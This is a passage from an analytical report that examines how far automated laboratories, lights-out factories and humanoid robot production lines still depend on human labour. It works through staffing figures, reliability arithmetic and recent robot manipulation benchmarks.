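The study also relied heavily on outside suppliers. One company produced the DNA in bulk, and at least six manufacturers supplied the instruments. Each test plate needed a second plate to hold its reagents, so the 480 designs used at least 960 plates. Smith and colleagues say that the main cost of experiments in an automated laboratory is reagents and consumables, not staff. Saving more on labour would therefore do little to reduce what such a laboratory has to buy.

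### Selling experiments by the run

Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) opened its laboratory to outside customers on 2 March as Ginkgo Cloud Lab, with more than 70 instruments. Prices start at $39 per run, according to Scientific American. On a later earnings call, Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) reported that the laboratory had 105 carts and ran day and night. It handled about 30 different protocols on an average day, or more than 100 runs including repeats. It can work 168 hours a week, compared with about 40 for a technician, and its equipment takes up a third of the space.

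Most individual steps in the lab run without people, but the whole operation does not, although Jason Kelly, the chief executive, told investors that it was a lab without people in it. During the GPT-5 study, it needed eight people for loading and manual tests and six for remote monitoring. If each of 100 daily runs needed one visit for loading and another for unloading, someone would have to step in every seven minutes on average. Staff can load many plates at once, which allows experiments to run overnight, but someone still has to restock the carts.

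A smaller laboratory can run with fewer people. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes a $1 million automated system at the Innovative Genomics Institute in California, staffed by one automation engineer and one microbiologist. The laboratory studies the gut microbes of cattle, a much narrower range of work than Ginkgo's.

Ginkgo charges $199 for a standard set of five tests on a drug candidate. It says Chinese competitors charge $1,000 to $2,500 for the same set, and Western ones $2,000 to $5,000. The low price doesn't prove that Ginkgo's costs are low, since the company lost $57 million that quarter on revenue of $20 million. Kelly acknowledges that it also still has plenty of manual laboratories.

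The automated part of a laboratory can grow quickly when the equipment is ready. Ginkgo installed about 50 new carts and had them running experiments in three weeks, but it had built the carts in advance, and people connected them and fixed the software faults that appeared as the system grew. Ginkgo is also building a 97-robot laboratory for the US Department of Energy, which should open by 2030. In August, Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) announced projects at four American universities.

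Remote access makes it easier for people with little training to run experiments, including harmful ones. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, raises this concern in Michigan Public's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (2026). A cloud laboratory can check who its customers are and what they are ordering before it accepts a job. Rules about well volumes and stock levels only test whether the equipment can run an experiment, so they cannot replace these checks. Staff who handle the materials might also notice a suspicious order, and a fully automated laboratory would lose that safeguard.

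### A-Lab and the powders it could not always identify

The University of California, Berkeley and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory operate A-Lab, which makes inorganic materials such as those used in batteries. Its robots weigh and mix powders, heat them in furnaces and put the products into an X-ray instrument. Software compares the X-ray patterns with those of known and predicted crystals and uses the results to help choose the next attempt.

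Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) introduced the laboratory in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. According to Chemistry World, they reported 17 days of independent operation, about 21 experiments a day, and 41 new compounds from 58 attempts (71%). Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none of the materials was new.

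Gerbrand Ceder, who runs A-Lab, defended the demonstration but conceded that a person could analyse the X-ray data better than the software had, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. The team later re-analysed the patterns by hand. *Author Correction*, by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, confirms 36 compounds and lists four as inconclusive. It drops another because the team had mistakenly included it in the software's training data. That leaves 36 successes from 57 attempts, or 63%. The correction also explains that "novel" meant new to the software that predicted the materials, not necessarily new to science.

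Novelty hardly matters to a workshop that needs a known material, though it matters a lot for a scientific paper. The uncertain identifications would be more serious for the workshop. Four of the 40 results were doubtful, which is one batch in ten, and a wrong powder could spoil every part made from it. The robots mixed and heated the powders without people, but people had to identify some of them.

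A-Lab still needs occasional human help. Its robots work through the night, but a jammed rack, a spill or an empty powder container can stop them. The system then alerts a graduate student, who looks through the cameras and tries to fix the problem remotely. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could press its start button.

More recent work at Berkeley moved the process into a sealed box of nitrogen for materials that air would damage. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory for Air-Sensitive Lithium Halide Spinel* (2026) describes two robot arms that pass samples to each other along a rail and an automatic balance that measures out powders to within 0.1%. The box must keep oxygen below 0.1 parts per million. Robots have an advantage over people here because people have to work through thick gloves, but a broken robot is also harder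 to reach inside the box. Each sample also needs a clean nickel crucible, a steel cap, and nickel balls for milling the powder.

### Teaching a laboratory new tasks

In the GPT-5 study, Ginkgo's staff wrote every protocol that the robots followed. AI agents are starting to take over this kind of work. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents photographs of a laboratory, details of its equipment and a scientific goal. The agents built a 3D simulation of the room, worked out which skills the robots lacked and practised them in the simulation. They then refined the movements on a real robot using its cameras and force sensors.

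This trial and error was too slow for routine chemistry, so once a movement worked reliably, the agent saved it as a program with sensor checks and instructions for recovering from common faults. The robot could then repeat the task without the agent unless something unexpected happened.

The team tested the system by making quantum dots, tiny semiconductor crystals that glow. The agents wrote a 236-command program for a liquid-handling robot, and an arm then sealed the plate and put it into a reader in 19 stages. A person provided the initial information and approved the plan. In a harder test, a robot learned to load an instrument designed for people to operate. It had to release a spring-loaded lock, pull out a drawer without seeing all of it and position a plate to within a fraction of a millimetre.

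This is important progress on tacit knowledge, because a saved program can record the feel of a sticking drawer as a sequence of forces and corrections. If the program transfers to other machines, it could also reduce setup work in a small factory. The name "self-building" overstates what the system does, though. Bai and colleagues say the process can start from an empty room, but the agents then design the layout and write the software, while people still have to buy and install the instruments. The team also tested how several linked workstations coordinate only in simulation.

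### Data and a few grams of protein

Cloud laboratories produce information and small samples, not machines. Over six months, the GPT-5 study tested recipes in 312 wells on each of 480 plates. Each well held 20 microlitres, for a total of about three litres. Even if every well had matched the best average yield that Smith and colleagues list for these plates, 0.78 grams per litre, the total would have been 2.3 grams of protein. The cell extract came from bacteria, which copy themselves, but the laboratory could not make another cart, robot arm or plate reader.

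Making machines also leaves less room for error than searching for better recipes. In a recipe search, a median variation of 17% between identical wells is acceptable because the laboratory can average four wells and repeat the interesting ones. A workshop has to make each part accurately enough to fit, since averaging can't correct a bad gear. It then has to handle and join parts of many different shapes, so a robot that is good at moving plates would be little help.

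A cloud laboratory could still help such a workshop choose materials, such as a better insulating coating for motor wire, a longer-lasting plating bath or a copper-filled plastic that doesn't melt at 12 volts. These problems involve mixing and measuring, so they suit the kind of search that GPT-5 carried out. The workshop would need different instruments from Ginkgo's, which mostly serve biology, and separate equipment to produce the chosen material by the kilogram.

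## Factories that run with the lights off

Cloud laboratories can work through the night, but people restock them every day. Journalists and consultants say a few factories run for weeks with the lights off. They most often cite a Japanese plant where robots build robots and a Dutch plant that makes electric shavers. Both plants are highly automated, but they need more human work than the usual figures suggest.

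### FANUC's robot factory

FANUC, a Japanese maker of robots, machine tools and controllers, announced its "unmanned" plant in September 1980. According to Freitas and Zachary, the company planned to employ 100 supervisory staff in the first year and produce about $70 million worth of goods. Within five years, it planned to produce $300 million worth with 200 people, less than a tenth of the workforce that an ordinary machine factory would need.

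FANUC's plant opened in January 1981. That May, a company spokesman told Cooper, for the newspaper article *Brother Robot*, that 30 robots were making 350 new ones a month. Staff worked there eight hours a day, and one employee watched through video cameras for the other sixteen. FANUC had developed a robot to take over from that employee, but if something went wrong, all it could do was switch the plant off. Freitas and Merkle report that the plant was uneconomic and eventually closed, and that FANUC revived the idea in 1998 with a two-armed robot that assembled smaller robots.

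The figures quoted today are more impressive. AMT's *Lights-Out Manufacturing* (2021), from an American trade association for machine-tool makers, reports production of about 50 robots every 24 hours and up to 30 days of operation without supervision. Manufacturing Dive repeats both figures with the word "reportedly". They date back at least to a 2003 article in the American magazine *Business 2.0*.

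*Direct input and output system* (Kusuda, 2008) gives the most specific support for the one-month figure. It describes FANUC's "720 h unattended continuous manufacturing system", and 720 hours is exactly 30 days. Kusuda interviewed the engineer who designed the material-handling equipment and argues that this equipment mattered as much as the robots. This is plausible, since a machine can only run alone for a month if it has a month's supply of material within reach.

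However, 720 hours looks more like a design target than a record. The machine-tool maker Mazak set the same target for a lathe with a FANUC robot loader at its British factory. *e-Bot Cell proves itself at MAZAK* (2008) quotes Mazak's machining manager, Dave Simkin, as saying that 720 hours "runs off the lips quite easily" until you understand everything that has to keep running, including cutting fluid, spare tools and the jaws that grip each part. Mazak also kept an operator in the area for two shifts a day to run a second lathe, which made the parts most likely to clog with metal shavings.

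FANUC claims less for its factories than popular accounts do. FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* mentions long unmanned hours, "including nights and weekends", only for machining. Robots assemble and test the amplifiers that drive its motors, but people work alongside robots to assemble machine-tool spindles and the heavy parts of moulding machines. FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* calls a sheet-metal factory that opened in 2000 the company's "first attempt at full automation", although the "unmanned" robot plant had opened 19 years earlier. After two decades of improvements, FANUC's goal for the sheet-metal factory is still to run it for long hours "with minimal staff".

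At a FANUC plant in Oshino, four workers per shift supervise robots that make robots, according to Tilley of the consulting firm McKinsey. If this is the plant that makes 50 robots a day, three eight-hour shifts of four workers add up to 96 hours of labor, or almost two hours per robot. That excludes the labor of making motors, castings and electronics in FANUC's other factories or at its suppliers. The figure of 50 a day must refer to a single plant or an earlier period, because the company made about 8,000 robots a month in 2021, or more than 260 a day, according to the International Federation of Robotics (*FANUC produces 750000th robot*).

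The popular claim probably combines the output of an assembly plant with the running time of a machining system. Even if both figures are right, they leave out the work of stocking the warehouse, repairing the machines and inspecting parts by eye.

### Nine workers or several dozen

Sources also disagree about the staffing of the Philips shaver plant in Drachten, in the north of the Netherlands. Machine Design's *Full Automation* (2023) lists 128 robots and nine quality-assurance workers. Tilley also counts nine people but calls them production workers. Markoff's *Skilled Work, Without the Worker* (2012), reported from the factory for the *New York Times*, gives the same 128 robot arms but "several dozen workers per shift".

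Markoff's figure is more reliable because he reported from the site and interviewed the engineer in charge of the line. If several dozen means 36, the plant had fewer than four robots per worker, rather than the fourteen implied by a count of nine workers. That count may include only the inspectors. The plant still needed only a tenth as many workers as Philips's shaver factory in Zhuhai, China, where people assembled the shavers by hand.

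*Automation Profiles* (Sprovieri, 2012) describes a shaver plant with nine assembly lines, each with five to eight independent cells. One robot bends two connector wires in three places and slips them into tiny holes, and others fit spindles and miniature gears. In many cells, a hopper tips a few parts onto a tray, which shakes to spread them out. A camera finds the parts lying the right way up, and a robot picks them up. To switch to a different part, somebody pours in the new parts and changes the camera program, so the plant can make about 600 shaver models.

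Philips says more than 1,500 people work at the site, including its product developers, which is many more than work on these lines. In 2024 the company decided to move production of baby bottles and other household products from Drachten to Indonesia and an outside supplier, according to DutchNews' *Philips to slash Drachten jobs, shift production to Indonesia* (2024). It kept production of shavers and electric toothbrushes in Drachten.

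### China's dark factories

Chinese companies and officials often use the term "dark factory", but they rarely publish headcounts. Wu and Hong (2026) visited two of these factories for *探访“黑灯工厂”*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua. At Shenyang Machine Tool, they saw almost nobody at ten at night. Driverless carts brought parts to more than ten large machining centres, and robot arms clamped the parts in place. The company has converted three workshops this way. Previously, each worker looked after one or two machines and loaded them by hand.

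A section manager said that production efficiency had risen by 50%. If he meant output per worker, the same output would still need two-thirds of the previous staff, though some of them may work only during the day. The company also uses AI to detect people smoking in the workshop, which suggests that people still go in.

The second example is an ore-grinding plant that belongs to a mining subsidiary of the steelmaker Ansteel. Two large rotating drums crush the ore, robots patrol and clean the building, and staff control the whole process from a centre two kilometres away. Wu and Hong don't say how many people work there or who repairs the drums.

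In 2002 the American company Air Products was already running small gas plants without full-time operators, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Working Without Workers* (2002). If a motor overheated or a valve stuck, an alarm alerted an operator at home, who tried to restart the process by computer and drove to the site if that failed. Grinding ore and separating gases suit remote control because the material flows through the same equipment all day and nobody has to fit parts together.

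A phone factory is a harder test. Roland Berger's *Building autonomous factories to solve the labor scarcity challenge* (2026) calls Xiaomi's plant in Beijing "nearly fully automated", with an estimated output of ten million phones a year, or about one every three seconds. At that volume, one minute of manual work per phone would require more than 90 full-time workers.

### Why a night is easier than a month

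The mean time between interventions shows how much human help a large plant needs:

interventions = number of machines × running hours ÷ mean time between interventions

A factory with 100 machines that each need a person every six hours would need 100 × 24 ÷ 6 = 400 interventions a day, or one every 3.6 minutes. Six hours is roughly how long the robotic cells described in the Autofac discussion often ran without help. If each intervention takes ten minutes, they add up to about 67 hours of work a day, enough for eight or nine people spread over three shifts. The factory would look almost empty, but it would soon stop without them.

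For 100 machines together to average only one intervention in 30 days, each would have to run for an average of 100 × 720 = 72,000 hours between interventions. That is more than eight years, or 12,000 times as long as before. Even then, if stoppages came at random, the chance of a month with none would be only 37%. Raising it to 90% would require about 683,000 hours, or 78 years, between interventions.

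Factories manage to run overnight with much less reliable machines because a stopped machine can wait until morning. Suppose each of the 100 machines runs for an average of 100 hours before it stops, and nobody restarts it. If *t* is the length of the unattended run in hours and *M* is the mean time between interventions, then:

share of machines still running at the end = *e*^(−*t*/*M*)

average output = (*M*/*t*) × (1 − *e*^(−*t*/*M*))

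| Unattended run | Machines still running at the end | Output, compared with no stoppages |
|---|---|---|
| 16-hour night | 85% | 92% |
| 66-hour weekend | 52% | 73% |
| 30 days | Less than 0.1% | 14% |

This factory loses only 8% of the night's output, and the morning shift restarts 15 machines. Over a month, almost every machine stops at least once. A factory can therefore run lights-out every night for years and still be far from running without people.

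Most of the better-documented runs last about as long as a weekend. Roland Berger reports that the engine maker MTU has a line for turbine blades and similar parts that can run unattended for up to 66 hours. A Japanese machine-tool factory can run for 72 hours, according to Seisanzai Japan's *Next-generation smart factory with 30% increase in MC production capacity* (2019). A small British toolmaker achieved longer runs with spark erosion, which shapes metal without touching it and leaves no long shavings. *Lights out EDM machine* (2002) reports that its robot-loaded cell could run for up to two weeks.

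### What makes the machines stop

In a machining plant, most of the remaining work has an automatic version, but that version usually covers only the predictable cases:

| Job | Automatic version | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Loading | Robots with cameras pick blanks out of a bin | Deliver the blanks, free tangled ones |
| Setting up a known part | A robot changes the jaws, and the machine loads a stored program | Prepare and test the first run of a new part |
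| Replacing worn tools | The machine switches to a duplicate | Refill the tool store |
| Removing shavings | Fluid and conveyors carry them away | Clear tangles, empty the containers |
| Clearing a minor stoppage | The robot tries again | Find out why it keeps failing |
| Inspection | A robot loads a measuring machine | Look for scratches and other visible flaws |
| Breakdown | The machine stops and sends an alarm | Diagnose and repair it |

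The work left to people is shrinking. In 2008 Mazak's manager listed jaw changes and cutting fluid among the obstacles to a 720-hour run. FANUC's *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory* describes a plant opened in 2024 that has automated both. But FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory*, about a plant with 13 large robot cells, still lists visual inspection and screw inspection as unsolved problems.

The main concern at the Tsukuba plant is minor stoppages, such as a camera failing to find a part. The robots there repeat the step instead of waiting for a person. This can greatly increase the mean time between interventions, even if the number of faults stays the same. If machines that stop every six hours clear 99% of the stoppages themselves, they need a person only every 600 hours. To reach 72,000 hours, they would have to clear all but one stoppage in 12,000.

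Rare faults can also be expensive. A professor who studied lights-out plants told the *Wall Street Journal* about a small shop that had taken an order for parts in a costly alloy. One night a die broke, and the machine had no way to alert anyone. In the morning the staff found metal all over the floor, and the accident wiped out the shop's profit for the quarter. A sensor could have prevented most of the damage, but only if somebody had foreseen that kind of failure.

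People can make machines less reliable too. Samuel Pierson, president of the American gear maker ABA-PGT, first tried to run machines unattended in 1974 and gave up because they couldn't keep making accurate parts for hours at a time. After better moulding machines came out in the 1990s, he put them in a separate building to stop workers from fiddling with them. He thought people kept machines going with small adjustments and never fixed the underlying fault. By 2002, fourteen of his machines were making gears overnight.

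Product changes are a bigger obstacle than long hours. Singh (2026), in *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?*, finds the most convincing results where a cell makes one part for weeks. A workshop with short runs rarely earns back the cost of the extra sensors and handling equipment. At Evans Findings, a small American metal-stamping company, machines ran unattended from 3 pm to 10:30 pm, yet the company made only about 5% of its products that way in 2002. Its owner aimed for 30–50%.

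### Who repairs the robots

A factory would still need repairs even if machines did all the production work. Yamafuji (2009), in *Unmanned Production Using Intelligent Robots*, calls the people who restore a stopped line "a human island" in an otherwise automated factory, and proposes replacing them with intelligent robots.

Software can predict some failures. A digital twin is a computer model of a machine that uses live sensor data to forecast wear. Singh reports that many factories have only a one-way version, which displays warnings but can't control the machine. Most projects are still trials or cover a single task, such as spotting unusual readings. A warning is of little use overnight if nobody is there to read it. A two-way version, or closed loop, could slow the machine, switch tools or shut it down safely, but replacing a worn bearing would still require a person and a spare.

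Designers can also reduce faults by changing the equipment. At its sheet-metal factory, FANUC changed the robot arms to reduce cable faults, replaced some wired devices with wireless ones and added equipment that cleans the dies. These improvements took more than 20 years of running the factory and learning what went wrong. An AI system could probably analyse fault records much faster, but it would still have to wait for slow wear to appear.

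Routine service alone would make a plant miss the 30-day target. If each of 100 machines needs one visit a year, the plant needs about eight visits a month. It could schedule them all on one day, and would then need a repair crew once a year instead of every few minutes. That would be real progress for a factory owner, but the plant would still eventually fail without the crew.

### Tesla's Model 3 line

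Tesla tried to automate much more of car assembly than its competitors did. The company planned to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017 but was making only about 2,000 at the end of March 2018. It removed a complicated network of conveyors that carried parts to the line, and brought in more workers. In April, Elon Musk wrote that "excessive automation" had been a mistake and that "humans are underrated". Tesla reached 5,000 a week at the end of June, partly by adding a more manual assembly line in a tent.

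One robot at Tesla laid fibreglass mats on top of the battery pack, but it struggled to pick up the soft material. Tesla then tested cars without the mats, found no difference in noise and dropped them. Flexible parts remain difficult for other manufacturers too, and Roland Berger recommends designing them out of products where possible.

The failure shows that automating a new and changing product all at once is risky. Tesla still kept many of its robots, and car makers have automated most welding and painting, so the failure does not show that robots can't assemble cars. In 2023 *Machine Design* wrote that the fully automated factory did not yet exist, although Tesla claimed its lines were more than 75% automated.

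### The last person out

Some of the strongest doubts come from people who build or buy automation. Steve Ward, an IBM manager, told the *Wall Street Journal* that he and his colleagues had once expected to assemble printers without people. They found that "to get the last person out cost a ton of money" and that the money was better spent making products easier to assemble. The roboticist Bran Ferren told Markoff that a factory has to have people around anyway, and that they are good at working out how to wiggle a radiator into place.

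Nieves (2026), in *The ‘Dark Factory’ Myth*, argues that factories still need people to fit flexible parts, deal with unexpected defects and launch new products. He runs a robotics company, so he has no obvious reason to play down what robots can do. But he also mentions a forecast that at least one car plant in China or the United States will assemble vehicles without people by 2030. Kuepper, Zhukov and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Deliver Fully Automated Factories?*, are more optimistic, arguing that generative AI and robots that adapt to their surroundings make lights-out factories more feasible.

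Kuepper and colleagues have a good case when it comes to the planning and diagnosis that take up much of a technician's time. AI has improved a lot since Nieves's examples became standard objections. Physical repairs are less certain, though manufacturers hope humanoid robots will take over some of them.

Much of the sceptics' argument is also about cost. If one technician can look after 20 machines, a company saves little by replacing that technician. The fact that few lights-out factories exist is therefore weak evidence that they are impossible. An owner who could not hire anyone would accept much higher costs, but would still need a way to fix the unusual faults that companies now leave to people.

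### Large plants with one kind of product

These factories differ from a small self-copying workshop in size, variety and inputs. FANUC's Tsukuba machining plant alone covers about 40,000 square metres. A plant that large can justify a special machine for a single step because it repeats that step thousands of times. Philips makes 600 models, but all are shavers with a similar construction.

A workshop that copies its own machines would have to make many different parts in small numbers. If it needed 500 kinds of part and made one batch of each in 30 days, it would have to switch to a new part every 86 minutes on average. Small crews have used automated machines to make this variety of parts for decades. Freitas and Zachary describe a 1970s system at Ingersoll-Rand with six computer-controlled machine tools that could make about 500 different parts. Three operators and a supervisor ran it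 on each 12-hour shift, doing work that would otherwise have taken about 30 machines and 30 operators. Robots could now do much of the loading, but every new part would still need a tested program and a secure way to hold it.

FANUC comes closest to closure because it makes much of its own equipment. Its machining plants produce parts for its robots, machine tools and moulding machines. Its robots load the machine tools, and its moulding machines make plastic parts for its motors and controllers. FANUC also casts, presses and paints many of the parts. But making all this takes a group of large factories, which still depend on other industries for metal, plastic, magnets and chips.

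The other plants buy nearly all their inputs. Philips's robots came from an American company, Adept, and a German firm designed and built the assembly lines. The shaver plant needs motors, blades, plastic and electronics every day. It doesn't make the robots or feeders that a second plant would need. If deliveries stopped, the plant would run out of parts long before most of its robots wore out.

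## Robots that assemble robots

People in automated factories still fit soft parts, clear tangles and repair whatever breaks. A special machine for each of these jobs would lengthen the parts list, but one general-purpose robot design could handle many of them. Humanoid robots, which have arms, hands and usually legs, are the most ambitious attempt at such a machine. If humanoids could also build more humanoids, a production system could make the robots that do its work.

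### XPeng's line for IRON

On 8 September 2026 the Chinese carmaker XPeng started a production line in Guangzhou for its humanoid robot IRON. At the launch, one robot completed final assembly and walked off the line. XPENG (2026) said that machines do more than 80% of the "core processes" and that mass production would begin by the end of the year. In November the company moved the start of mass production to January 2027, according to TechNode's *XPeng plans January production of IRON humanoid robot* (2026).

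XPeng has not defined "core processes". Humanoid.guide's *XPeng commissions production line for IRON humanoid robot* notes that the announcement doesn't identify the assembly or test steps counted in the 80%, and gives no capacity, yield or cost. 快科技's *全球第一条！小鹏人形机器人自动化产线启用* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes automation from component assembly to assembly of the complete robot.

Yang (2026), in *具身智能泡沫褪去，车企“造人”要过三道生死关*, reports that IRON shares 85% of its supply chain with XPeng's cars, which covers motors, batteries, control computers and cooling. Most of these presumably reach the line as finished units. The other 15% consists of parts that cars don't have, such as the hands, the smallest joints, the wiring in the fingers and wrists, and the soft skin. The automated line does not cover these parts, which take a lot of manual work, so XPeng has automated the work that most resembles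 building cars.

A line can still need a large crew when people do only a small share of the steps. *XPeng's IRON Humanoid Is Heading to the Factory Floor* (Faisal, 2026) reports that XPeng built its line to finish a robot every two and a half minutes. Suppose assembly has 24 steps and machines do 19 of them, or 79%. If each of the five manual steps took 20 minutes, the line would need eight people at each manual station, or 40 per shift, to keep up.

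Yang also puts the first-pass yield, the share of units that pass inspection without rework, at only 60–75%. XPeng's announcement did not include this figure. If it applies to complete robots, somebody would have to diagnose and fix 250 to 400 of every 1,000 robots produced each month. Yields normally rise as a factory gains experience, so this one will probably rise too.

FANUC's robots were making robots in 1981, but XPeng's chairman, He Xiaopeng, presented the line as the world's first case of this. XPeng has not announced any role for IRON in building more IRONs. The first units will greet customers and guide visitors in XPeng's showrooms. Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Production Set for January 2027, Official Debut Slated for Q2* (2026) reports that nearly 10,000 people from the car division are supporting the robot's development.

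### Capacity and output

Other companies also give figures for capacity more often than for output. In April 2026, the Chinese company Leju opened a pilot line in Shenzhen for Roban 2, a research and teaching robot. Its larger factory in Foshan has 24 precision assembly processes, and every robot must pass 77 inspections and 41 tests that simulate working conditions, according to China Daily's *Shenzhen launches first humanoid robot production line* (2026).

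| Line | Stated capacity | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| XPeng, Guangzhou | One robot every 2.5 minutes | One robot at the September launch |
| Leju, Shenzhen | One every two hours; 500–1,000 a year | Not given |
| Leju, Foshan | One every 30 minutes; more than 10,000 a year | Not given |
| Tesla, Fremont | Not given | Production was due to start around September, slowly |

Leju's figures are consistent with each other. Making 10,000 robots at one every 30 minutes takes 5,000 hours, or about 14 hours a day for a year. XPeng's are harder to reconcile, because its line could finish 1,000 robots in 42 hours at full speed, but the company's first production target is 1,000 a month. Either the line will run far below its design speed, or the supply of parts will limit it. The hands are the most likely bottleneck, since they account for a quarter of the robot's cost and people do much of the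 work on them.

Elon Musk once predicted that Tesla would build about 10,000 of its Optimus humanoids in 2026. In January he admitted that none were doing useful work yet, according to Electrek's *XPeng starts IRON humanoid robot production as Tesla Optimus stalls*. In September, Tesla was still converting a car production line to build the robot.

Yang puts industry-wide shipments in the first half of 2026 at 22,000 humanoids, most of them prototypes. He also cites an industry view that fewer than 10% go into continuous industrial work and the great majority go to universities and exhibitions.

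Leju also reports that more than 95% of its main humanoid, KuaFu, is "localized", meaning that Chinese suppliers make the parts. This helps protect Leju against trade restrictions but doesn't show what its own factory can make.

### Sorting brackets and tying knots

Whether humanoids could take over the remaining jobs depends on what they can do with their hands. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest robot-control model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. Apollo 2, a humanoid from the American company Apptronik, used the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. It succeeded 96% of the time at taking metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placing them in containers in the order the cars on the line needed them.

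That is a strong result for a humanoid in a real factory, and Apptronik's chief executive said performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the production line. But the robot was sorting parts for other workers to fit. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Google did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts the robot made or how fast the line was moving.

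In another trial, which gives a better idea of endurance, a wheeled humanoid made by the British company Humanoid moved containers for more than eight hours at a Siemens electronics plant in Germany. The Next Web's *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens’ Erlangen plant* (2026) reports a rate of 60 moves an hour and a success rate above 90%. Eight hours at that rate is 480 moves, so up to 48 could have failed, or one every ten minutes. Both trials would probably count as pilots on the scale in Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, which places pilots one level below proven commercial use.

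Laboratory tests cover more of the movements that assembly and repair require:

| Task | Model | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a toolbox lid | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 93% |
| Untying a ribbon bow | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 70% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 52% |
| Precise insertion, with a two-fingered gripper | Gemini Robotics 2 | 89.6% |
| Unscrewing a light bulb, with a five-fingered hand | Gemini Robotics 2 | 92% |
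| Screwing in a light bulb, with the same hand | Gemini Robotics 2 | 36% |
| Fitting a part onto a cart, in simulation | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

The results for version 2.5 come from 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The earlier model, Gemini Robotics 2, never completed any of these three tasks. Google released it only in July, so progress has been fast.

Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports success rates of 92% for unscrewing a light bulb and 36% for screwing one in. These results matter for repair because replacing a bulb takes both movements, which together would succeed about 33% of the time (0.92 × 0.36). Taking something apart is easier because the robot doesn't have to line up a thread while turning.

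General-purpose language models can now control robots too, usually by writing code. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test of ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. Each model practised a task five times, kept its notes and code, and then tried the task in ten new scenes with a different room and layout. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It never failed at fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor had brought, the task closest to factory assembly. Soft and awkward objects were much harder. In 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

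The robotics company XDOF tests models on real robots, repeating each of 16 two-armed tasks 30 times. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model to tie a knot in a rope and to spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts. The knot is the most relevant result for cables because a rope, like a cable, changes shape as the robot moves it. Plugging in a cable is harder in one respect, since the connector must line up precisely.

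None of the ten simulated tasks involved finding a fault or replacing a broken part. The only evidence about repair is indirect and comes from movements like unscrewing and inserting.

### Ten steps, fifty steps

A success rate of 96% sounds close to finished, but assembling a machine requires many steps in a row. If every step succeeds with probability *p* and one failure ruins the product:

chance of completing *n* steps = *p*ⁿ

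A robot that succeeds at each step 96% of the time completes ten steps in a row 66% of the time and fifty steps 13% of the time. To complete 200 steps 90% of the time, it would need a success rate of 99.95% per step, or about one failure in 1,900 steps.

People also make mistakes during assembly, but they usually notice a dropped screw and pick it up. Let *c* be the share of failures that a robot notices and can undo, and suppose it then gets one more try:

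chance of completing a step = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *c* × *p*

With *p* at 96%, this gives:

| Failures noticed and undone | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 13% | Less than 0.1% |
| Half | 81% | 35% | 1.5% |
| 90% | 95% | 76% | 34% |
| All | 98% | 92% | 73% |

For a long assembly, catching errors therefore helps far more than making each step slightly more reliable. Raising *p* from 96% to 97% without any recovery would increase the fifty-step figure only from 13% to 22%. The formula is optimistic in assuming that the second try is as likely to work as the first. A robot that drops a part because it has misjudged the shape may drop it again.

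The robot in the Mercedes-Benz trial probably already recovered from some failed steps. Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, while a second model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the whole job. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a version that can check whether a step has worked and suggest corrections. If the 96% includes second attempts, the table overstates how much more the robot could gain from retrying.

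RoboColiseum, a simulated test of four language models, provides the most direct evidence on recovery. According to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, the researchers removed parts of the control system one at a time. Removing feedback on how far each movement had missed its target reduced success at following instructions from 90% to 80%. The average task took 58 minutes instead of 33 because the model needed twice as many decisions.

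With a record of its past actions, the system put a block into a box in all four layouts that the team tried. Without the record, it succeeded in two. In the other two, the robot picked up the block but then kept repeating the same failed movement. Four layouts are too few to measure the effect accurately, but these failures indicate that a robot needs to remember that an approach has failed before it can try another.

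Robots can do some of this learning by trial and error when mistakes are harmless. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The result was very good after five iterations. A spoiled painting wastes a sheet of paper, but a crossed thread or torn cable may ruin a part that the workshop cannot replace.

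Robots are also slow at difficult tasks. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a test with real robots, at about 30 minutes and $115 of computing per completed task. That is too slow for XPeng's line, but perhaps not for a small workshop. An assembly with 200 such tasks would take 100 hours and cost $23,000 in computing, if failed attempts did no damage. If progress continues for a year at the pace seen since September, Playground expects the best model to complete nine in ten of these tasks, in about three minutes each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter.

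### Does a robot need to feel?

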